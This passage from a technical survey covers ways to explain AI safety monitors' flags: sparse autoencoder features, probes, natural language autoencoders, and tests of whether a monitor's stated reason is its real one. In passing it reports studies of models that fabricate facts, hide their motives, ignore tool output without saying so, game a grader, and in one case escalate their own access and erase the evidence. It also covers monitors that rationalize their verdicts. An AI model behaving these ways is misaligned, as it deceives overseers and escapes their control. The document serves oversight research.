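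GateWatch may have this weakness partly because it ranks each feature on its own before building any rules. Suppose every bad run either reads credentials or deploys something, but not both, while every clean run does both or neither. If half the runs in each group read credentials and half deploy something, each feature scores zero in the ranking. GateWatch would then probably discard both, even though a single XOR of the two would separate bad runs from clean ones perfectly.

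A readable rule lets people notice when a monitor has learned a shortcut, meaning a pattern that happens to predict the label in one dataset but has little to do with the question. Spanioli and David say their rules reveal such shortcuts. They discuss few examples, but the published rules contain some likely ones. A rule that judges with 80% accuracy whether sentences are grammatical uses one feature described as financial performance and scientific findings and another described as legal terms. A rule for whether a passage answers a question uses features described as intellectual property, social activism and crisis terminology. Either these rules rely on shortcuts or the feature descriptions are wrong, and the rules alone don't show which.

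Accuracy can be misleading too. GateWatch scored 98.84% at recognizing AI-generated text, one of the ten tasks where it matched or beat the full SAE probe. But 98.8% of the test examples belonged to one class, so always predicting that class would have scored about as well.

The people who maintain a monitor might reasonably give up a few points of accuracy to be able to see a suspicious rule before deployment. It is less clear that the rules would help reviewers. Spanioli and David did not test whether people understand them better than a list of a probe's largest weights, and they did not try GateWatch on live agents.

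### Features for whole turns

An SAE that works token by token produces far too much output for a long run. If each of the coding run's 400 steps had 500 tokens and each token had 128 active features, a reviewer would face 25.6 million feature strengths. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reduces this number by averaging the activations over all the tokens in a turn, which is one message from the user or the assistant, and training an SAE to reconstruct the average. If each step counted as one turn, the run would have 51,200 feature strengths, or 128 per step.

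Averaging cancels out details that vary from token to token and keeps what the tokens have in common. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The token-level features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged features included "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles," which is much closer to what a reviewer would want to know.

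Der and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge in two tests. In the first, the judge read a list of feature descriptions and picked the matching turn out of ten. It was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with token-level features, whose descriptions often mention specific words. In the second, the judge decided which list described a turn more completely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that the judge preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time, and the full paper gives 79.7%.

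The preference depends heavily on the judge's setup. When the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, the preference for turn-averaged features fell to 51%, no better than chance. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the preference was 84% with this technique and 68% without it. Turn-averaged features also scored higher on a measure that compared the meanings of the descriptions numerically, without a judge, but only by 0.66 to 0.62.

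In a flagged run, turn-averaged features might show a reviewer that step 212 involved access keys and step 305 involved a transfer to an outside address. Token-level features might then show which words in those steps triggered the probe. Averaging could still hide a very short suspicious passage in a long step. Nobody has yet tested this approach on agents' runs, which contain far more code and command output than the conversations in the training data.

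Turn-averaged SAEs also suit probes that average activations over a turn. Their normalized error on averaged activations was 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a token-level SAE applied to the same averages, so splitting such a probe's score among SAE features would probably leave a smaller remainder.

### What drove the probe and what drove the agent

All the methods so far explain the monitor's score, but a reviewer may read the result as an explanation of the agent's behavior. For example, a "stolen credentials" feature might contribute 1.4 points only because the agent opened a security guide about credential theft. The feature raised the probe's score but may have had no effect on what the agent did.

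A team can test whether a feature drove the probe's score by subtracting the feature from the activation and recalculating the score, which takes almost no computation. Testing whether the feature drove the agent's behavior requires subtracting it while the model is running and checking whether the behavior changes.

Tiwari and colleagues did both with Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and removed 16 SAE features at a time. They chose the features by overlap with the probe's weights, estimated influence on the model's answer, or other combinations of measures. The last column gives the change in the probe's score relative to the score's original size.

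| Features removed | Answers that changed | Change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by strength and overlap together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both overlap and influence | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest overlap | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest influence | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features with the highest overlap moved the probe's score three times as much as those high in both overlap and strength (top row), but changed only half as many answers. A feature's effect on the probe's score is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model's answers. The top row is more encouraging for explanations that split the score among features, because the split also uses both overlap and strength. An explanation that ranks features by the probe's weights alone ignores strength and is more likely to mislead.

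Even the best set of features changed fewer than one in five answers, and removing the probe's entire direction changed only 18.1%. The changes also didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high on both measures turned 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model giving one-word answers, which is very different from an agent choosing actions over 400 steps.

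A study of tool use found a similar gap between detecting a behavior and causing it. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, looked at individual neurons, the basic computing units inside a model's layers, in six models. The neurons revealed three kinds of failure:

- One or two neurons were enough to predict that a model would leave out a tool call it needed.
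- Between 2 and 16 predicted that it would make an unnecessary call.
- About 128 were needed to detect a call with the wrong arguments.

For the first two, the detectors had an AUROC of about 0.90 to 1.00 before the model had written anything. Detecting a missing call in advance could help with flags about something the agent failed to do, by giving the reviewer a specific point in the run to check.

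However, the few neurons in these detectors are not special. When Ke and colleagues allowed the detector thousands of neurons, randomly chosen ones worked almost as well as selected ones, with AUROC differing by at most 0.011. Changing the neurons that a detector relied on affected the model's behavior no more than changing control neurons. Shifting the combined output of a much larger set whenever a detector predicted a failure did have an effect, cutting unnecessary calls from 13.1% to 2.6%. The signal seems to be spread widely through the model, so an explanation that cites two neurons would describe the detector accurately but wrongly suggest that those neurons caused the model's behavior.

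Removing a feature can also lead to the opposite mistake, because the effect may be small even when the model uses the information that feature represents. Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-word feature usually made the model less likely to produce that word. But with the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word returned to near its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, apparently because other features carried the same information. So a team that removed the access-key feature and saw no change could not conclude that the keys were irrelevant to the agent.

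Attribution graphs aim to trace the model's own output back through its features. Each link in the graph estimates how much one feature affects another in a later layer. Der and colleagues built one for a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, using features averaged over each turn. The graph linked the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and linked that feature to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. A similar graph built from token-level features led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON."

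That was a single conversation, and the researchers assembled the final graph by hand. In a more systematic test, they wrote 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose every time, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Effects this small would be hard to use as evidence about why an agent uploaded a file.

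Even a clear causal result might not show whether the agent in the coding run innocently used the access key to upload its sample file or uploaded the key itself. Removing the access-key feature could stop the upload in both cases.

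## Turning internal activations into written descriptions

A list of features such as "passwords and access keys" and "sending data elsewhere" fits both readings of the coding run. A reviewer would learn more from a sentence about what the agent was doing at step 305, such as "confirming that the storage fix works" or "getting the keys out before anyone looks." Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write descriptions like these from a model's activations, and they have helped researchers at Anthropic find the causes of several odd behaviors. But many details in the descriptions are false, and the training score doesn't show which ones.

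Like SAE features, an NLA's descriptions of the agent's activations can help explain a flag from a probe, but not one from a separate language-model monitor. To explain the monitor's flag, a team would need another NLA for the monitor's own activations.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to understand. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information. For a single activation, the process has four steps:

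1. The original model reads a passage, and the software records its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in the place of one word's usual numbers. It writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads z and outputs a rebuilt activation, AR(z).
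4. Training adjusts both copies to bring AR(z) closer to h.

The quantity that training reduces is the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ].

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the correct answer h is known. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a smaller reconstruction error more likely.

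Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always rebuilt the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

The part of an activation that a written description misses could include whatever raised a probe's score, as with an SAE's remainder. A team could check by running the probe on the activation rebuilt from the description, after rescaling it to the original's length. If the original activation at step 305 scores 3.1 and the rebuilt one scores 1.0, the description has left out most of what raised the score.

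The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. They therefore use a warm start, in which both models first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads passages that break off at random points and summarizes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the break. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training, during which a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

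The warm start keeps the descriptions readable, but the verbalizer also learns how to describe a model's thoughts from summaries that are another model's guesses. A confident phrase about what the agent "intends" may come as much from those summaries as from the activation.

### Word lists and direct questions

Two other methods also turn activations into text. The logit lens requires no training. A language model normally chooses its next token by applying a final calculation to the activation from its last layer. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer's activation and lists the k most likely tokens:

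LLₖ(h) = topₖ( W · norm(h) ),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the matrix that converts an activation into a score for every token. At step 305 the list might include "key," "storage" and "upload." It is cheap to produce, but it doesn't show how the words are related.

An activation oracle is a model that researchers train to answer questions about an activation. The training questions have known answers, such as which instruction the model received earlier. A reviewer could then ask the oracle their own questions, for example whether the agent is hiding something.

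The drawback is that the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up story about how memorable a brand name was. They argue that an NLA's descriptions are stronger evidence because no question prompts them. For example, an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" This seems right, although the warm start also biases the verbalizer toward some descriptions.

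### The tool result that Claude ignored

A case from pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how researchers can turn a description into a hypothesis and test it. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which was secretly rigged to return 492. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but instructed the model to report results accurately. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

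The transcript alone doesn't show why. Claude might have misread the output, trusted its own arithmetic or deliberately misled the user about what the tool returned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on tokens throughout the transcript. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had returned to that answer instead of using the tool's result. Some descriptions also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

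They then checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to the answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the 91 features had more influence.

The graph supports the claim about where 491 came from. It doesn't test the claim that the model noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive. That second claim matters most to a reviewer looking for misconduct, and it still depends on where the word "deception" appeared in the descriptions.

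In another case, the researchers checked the NLA's descriptions against training data instead. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

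For the coding run, the check could be much simpler. If descriptions at step 305 keep mentioning access keys, the uploaded file may contain them, and the reviewer can open it to find out.

### Which parts of a description to trust

To study confabulations, which are fluent but false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims an NLA made about a passage and compare them with the passage. They found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat as training continued. Denamganaï (2026) reports in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that on *WorkspaceBench*, another test of such tools, nearly every NLA description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

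Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's claims about a passage's theme were true more often than its claims about names, quotations and other details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA got the subject right but named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Most of the false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim in the final token's description. A reviewer could likewise give more weight to "access keys" if it appears at eight tokens out of ten than if it appears at one. But mistakes can recur too, because the descriptions come from the same verbalizer and neighboring activations contain much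 of the same information.

The researchers also tried using the reconstructor to check claims by deleting one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results for individual claims were too noisy to identify the false ones reliably.

These checks all concern claims about the text, which a reviewer can verify by reading it. It isn't clear that the same rules of thumb apply to claims nobody can look up, such as the claim that the agent "wanted to avoid attention."

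NLAs can also miss a suspicion that the model puts in writing. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than a search of the model's own words did. One reason is that the researchers generated descriptions for only 50 random tokens from each response, and a response could run to thousands of tokens. But the suspicion was also missing from descriptions of the tokens right next to where the model wrote it. So if no description of the coding run mentions theft, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't steal anything.

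### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

Denamganaï proves that a high FVE can't establish that the descriptions are true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "stealing the keys" wherever it would have written "testing the keys," and vice versa. If the reconstructor reverses the swap before it rebuilds the activation, its output and the FVE stay the same, but a reviewer who reads the descriptions gets the wrong idea about every run that involves keys.

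In general, let σ be any one-to-one rewriting of texts into other texts, and AV the verbalizer. If AV applies σ and AR undoes it, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV.

The two sides produce the same reconstructions, so they get the same score on any metric that depends only on the reconstructions. However high the FVE is, it can't guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings.

The proof shows that misleading NLAs with high scores are possible, but not that training produces them. Denamganaï accepts that the FVE and the usefulness of the descriptions may still rise together in practice, and the warm start pushes the verbalizer toward ordinary English. But in an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, the main training did little to correct a bad start. They gave one NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70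 of a standard NLA. A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA. The standard NLA had started at 21%, so training for better reconstruction had made its claims less plausible.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstruction depends on individual claims. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions written by a published NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and changed each to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing a description also did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score seems to reflect the general subject of the text much more than the details.

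The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor still relied on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored this wording, so a team could look for codes by comparing the two reconstructors.

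Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object on more philosophical grounds that a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without explaining what the activation does. For example, in the invented description "handling access keys in order to steal them," the reconstructor may need only "handling access keys." If "in order to steal them" doesn't affect the reconstruction, training doesn't penalize the NLA for adding it, whether or not it is true. If it does affect the reconstruction, training rewards it for improving the result, which false words can also do.

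Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that the descriptions capture more than the topic. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description and rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. When they added the difference between these two activations to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

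Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the edited words pick out a direction that affects the model's choice, but not that the model held a belief about its reward. An internal representation of the task's instructions might respond in the same way. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but it does test the description against the model's behavior, which the FVE doesn't do.

### How much a reader learns from a description

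Denamganaï also measured how well a reader can tell true statements from false ones with an NLA's help. The tests used 96 real conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user asked for, and up to eight false versions that each changed one or two claims. A language-model judge then had to pick the true account after reading either the transcript or an NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation.

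The judge's score A is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half. Sometimes the wording of the accounts gives the answer away, so Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from an unrelated conversation to get a baseline score F. The gain from the right evidence is then

gain = (A − F) / (1 − F).

With descriptions of Qwen's activations, A was 0.615 and F was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12%. The table also gives results after Denamganaï reworded the true account so that the judge couldn't rely on its similarity to the false ones.

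| What the judge read | Gain, original wording | Gain, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript (Qwen) | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA description (Qwen) | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA description (Gemma) | 26% | 25% |

The other methods did no better. On the original wording, an activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The oracle might do better with specific questions, since Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text."

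The descriptions were still somewhat informative. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the judge reading Qwen's descriptions ranked the true account above 86% of them. This fits the other evidence that NLAs capture themes better than details. For a flagged run, a description might show whether the agent was repairing storage or running a deployment, but not whether an upload went to the project's own storage or to an outside server.

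The comparison puts NLAs at a disadvantage. The judge saw one description of a single activation, while a reviewer could read many. That activation also may not have contained all the details, since a simple probe that read it directly gained only 17%. The near-perfect result for the transcript comes partly from the test's design, because Denamganaï kept only false accounts that another judge had rejected after reading the transcript.

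A description can't add information about a question that the transcript already answers, so NLAs would be most valuable for questions it leaves open. Denamganaï tested one such question, whether a hint changed a model's answer, by giving the models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, but running the model without the hint shows whether the hint changed its answer.

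Probes could partly distinguish the two cases from the model's activation just before it answered, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. Yet none of the NLAs' 465 descriptions for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%. The test covered only one token position, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint.

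Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked a similar question about a much wider range of behavior. They had an AI agent look for unexpected responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b," the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

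The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. In some trials, Opus could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or SAE features up to five times. None of these tools improved Opus's predictions for either of the two models tested. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

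Opus used the tools, which sometimes helped but misled it about as often. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. In the coding run, the descriptions might likewise mention both access keys and an upload without showing whether the keys led to the upload, which is where the two readings of the run differ.

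Bazzani and Mossing (2026) suggest in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. That could explain many of these failures, but not the ones in Denamganaï's hint test, where the probes did find such information.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training a model to predict how edits would change its own behavior. Training improved predictions on new cases, including prompts from a different source. For a flagged run, though, it may be simpler to make the edit and rerun the model.

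### Where descriptions have helped

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding with another method before fully trusting it. In the tool-call case, the attribution graph provided part of that confirmation.

Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works least well in the cases where people most need it. Researchers can check a hypothesis about arithmetic, but they may have no way to check one about a hidden goal or deliberate deception. This is a serious problem for audits of a model's character. It is less serious for a flagged run, because a reviewer can often answer the important question without looking inside the model, for example by finding out where a file went.

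The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide this motive. It then asked AI auditors to explain the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. When the auditors had no access to the training data, those with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools.

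This is consistent with the results of Karvonen and colleagues. In the auditing game, training had given the model a secret that its conversations didn't reveal, so its activations contained information that the transcripts lacked. In ordinary conversations, a capable reader can often work out the cause from the transcript. NLAs may therefore help more with flags that come from a hidden tendency in the agent's model than with flags that can be explained from the transcript.

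Bazzani and Mossing describe a case that resembles the guilty reading of the coding run. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. In the NLA's descriptions, the cleanup was an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript already contained the suspicious actions, and the descriptions added a possible motive.

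### Making descriptions more accurate and affordable

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims in NLAs for Qwen3-8B. After the normal training, they added a short phase in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text, rewarding specific, correct claims and penalizing false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate without much harm to most other abilities.

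Applying the same kind of pressure throughout training made the descriptions vague. One passage was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola. The NLA trained with constant fact-checking described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely" at a university. That is safer, but a reviewer would learn little from a similarly vague description of step 305, such as "a file operation, likely involving a network."

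The fact-checking also did not cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge couldn't verify them. The fact-checking may therefore make an NLA more accurate about which file the agent opened but not about why the agent opened it.

Dingeto proposes changing the agent's model instead. During training, extra predictors encourage the model to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. The probe can then check what the NLA writes about those facts. In a small language model, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But a team would have to choose the facts in advance and change the agent in order to monitor it.

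Another obstacle is the amount of text an NLA generates, about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. If each step of the coding run is 500 tokens long, describing every token in the run would produce 100 million tokens of text. Describing only the tokens in steps 212 and 305 would produce 500,000, so it makes sense to find the suspicious steps with another method first.

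Bazzani and Mossing reduced the cost by averaging the activations over a window of w tokens and describing the average:

h̄ = (1/w) Σ hⱼ/‖hⱼ‖.

Dividing each activation vector by its length gives every token the same weight. An NLA was trained on single tokens and on windows of 4, 16, 64 and 256 tokens. With 256-token windows, the coding run would need about 780 descriptions instead of 200,000.

As with windows of steps, averaging hides a signal that only a few tokens contain. In one test, models had learned to keep a word secret, and the descriptions revealed it mainly at the start of the response, so wider windows made it harder to detect. But when a model invented information, the evidence was spread over the whole passage, and detection improved as the window widened, until the window was longer than the passage.

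The invented information came from 62 clerical tasks that were impossible to complete, for example because a tool was broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B reliably made up the missing fact without admitting it. Some of the NLA's descriptions of these passages contained phrases such as "mock license records," which suggest that the model represented the information as fake. Only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without an invention wrongly suggested that something was fake.

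This is one of the few tests of NLAs on agent-like work, and it concerns something a reviewer would want to know. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use them to compare versions of the NLA. They also didn't compare the NLA with a monitor that reads the transcript. The transcript would show that the tool had failed and that the reported fact had no source. At a 1% false alarm rate, the 780 descriptions of an honest run would produce about eight false alarms.

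## Testing whether a stated reason is the monitor's real reason

A language-model monitor can write a reason beside its score. For the coding run, it might write, "The agent read a credentials file at step 212 and retried a failed login at steps 214 and 215, which suggests it was trying out stolen keys." Even if the agent took those steps, something else may have led the monitor to give a score of 82. The stated reason would then be a rationalization, because it would justify a verdict it did not produce.

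A rationalization is harder to spot than a confabulation because every statement in it may be true, so finding one usually requires an experiment on the monitor.

### Reasons written before and after the score

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the monitor writes its score first, the reason it writes afterward can't have affected the score. Once the model has written a score of 82, for example, it produces a reason that fits 82. That reason may still describe the true cause of the score, but nothing in the process requires it to.

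A reason written before the score can affect it, but the monitor may have settled on a verdict before writing the reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), simple probes could predict a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations toward a different answer, the model switched to it. The reasoning it then wrote sometimes relied on invented facts or didn't support the answer.

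Reasoning written before a verdict can still affect it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare texts, much as a monitor scores trajectories. Most judges became less consistent when they gave a verdict without reasoning first. On hard comparisons, the weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

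When a monitor writes its reasoning before its score, the probability it gave to other scores doesn't show how settled it was. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that the reasoning already contains a verdict by the time the judge gives its score, and the judge just copies it. A paragraph that ends "this is highly suspicious" will lead to a confident high score whether or not the paragraph gives the real cause.

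Some training methods may teach models to rationalize. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) discusses guardrails, models that screen users' prompts for unsafe requests. Developers often make training examples by giving a larger model a prompt and its correct label, then asking it to justify the label. A guardrail trained on these examples learns to write reasons for verdicts that were fixed in advance.

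### Judges that follow labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether irrelevant labels change a judge's verdicts and reasons. Five small models each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, both summaries in a pair were paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels in five ways:

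- no labels;
- labels presenting one summary as a language model's work and the other as the work of an older method;
- the same labels swapped;
- impressive-looking badges that carried no information;
- swapped labels first, followed by the original ones.

In the standard set-up, the judge gave a verdict and then a short explanation. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred the summary labeled as a language model's work.

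| Judge | No labels | Labels | Uninformative badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels probably have less influence when one text is clearly better, but a flagged run with two plausible readings is also a close call.

The explanations also changed, even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). That seems too large for two explanations of the same pair of summaries, so the exact figures are doubtful. The judges also reversed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the swapped labels were replaced with the original ones. This is weaker evidence than the table, because there was no comparison group that was only asked to reconsider,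 and the paper's text and tables disagree about the effect of swapped labels.

The researchers also tried an "evidence lock." The judge first writes notes with quotations, then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer edit. Reversals fell to between 5% and 22%, and labels barely affected the choices, but mostly because the judge called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. A tie was the right answer here, but a monitor has to give a score. A monitor could also pick quotations to suit a verdict it had already reached.

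### Models that don't disclose what shaped their answers

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a known cause into models' reasoning. They gave three models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century," and the answers almost always included Einstein. They then added an instruction to the model's private reasoning to leave Einstein out, with either an absurd justification (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists have misused Einstein's name). Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

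With 100 samples per request and condition, the study produced 45,000 lists and 30,000 follow-up answers. An answer counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted justification and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Still listed the item: absurd | Still listed the item: plausible | Disclosed: absurd | Disclosed: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
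| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

So the inserted reasoning usually changed the answer, and the models usually gave some other explanation, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists.

The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low because, judging by the number of follow-ups, the researchers questioned the model even when Einstein was still on the list and there was nothing to disclose. Leaving out those cases could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible justifications to as much as 63%, but its rate for absurd ones would still be only about 7%.

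This suggests that asking a monitor "Why did you flag this run?" afterwards is a poor way to learn its real reason. A company should instead keep the reasoning the monitor wrote before it gave the score, and test that.

### Checking the cited steps against the log

The easiest test is to look up every step the reason cites. Software can confirm that the agent opened a credentials file at step 212 and that steps 214 and 215 were failed logins. This catches invented evidence, such as the nonexistent steps that Mohammadi's monitor sometimes named, and takes little enough compute to run on every flag.

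Claims about what didn't happen take more work to check. To verify "the agent never had permission to use these keys," someone has to search the whole record and perhaps the project's access rules.

A correct citation shows that the evidence exists, but not that it affected the monitor's suspicion score. Exact-match scoring has the same limit because it only checks whether the step the monitor named matches a labeled one.

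### Removing the cited steps

The deletion test works as it did for single steps, except that it removes all the cited steps at once. Researchers call the resulting drop in score comprehensiveness. The earlier example involved a monitor that responded strongly to step 212. Suppose this one behaves differently:

| Steps removed | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | – |
| 212, 214 and 215 (cited) | 78 | 4 |
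| Three random steps, on average | 81 | 1 |
| 305, the upload (not cited) | 35 | 47 |

The random deletions serve as a baseline, because removing any step may change the score a little. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes the principle that removing important information should matter more than removing random information. Here, removing the cited steps changes the score only slightly more than removing random ones. The run still scores well above the threshold of 70 without the cited steps, but falls far below it without the upload. The stated reason therefore does not explain the flag.

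Before rejecting the reason, the team should check whether the same information appears elsewhere. Even with step 212 deleted, the monitor can infer that the agent read the credentials if the agent's reasoning at step 213 mentions "the key I just read." The team can test for this by deleting every mention of credentials. The reason is wrong if the score stays near 78, but if it drops to 40, the credentials did matter and the reason only cited too few steps.

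Testing one reason with 20 random comparisons takes about two dozen readings of the record. Testing one reason for each of the 50 or so trajectories that Anthropic's researchers read each week would take about 1,200 readings, a small addition to what the monitors already read.

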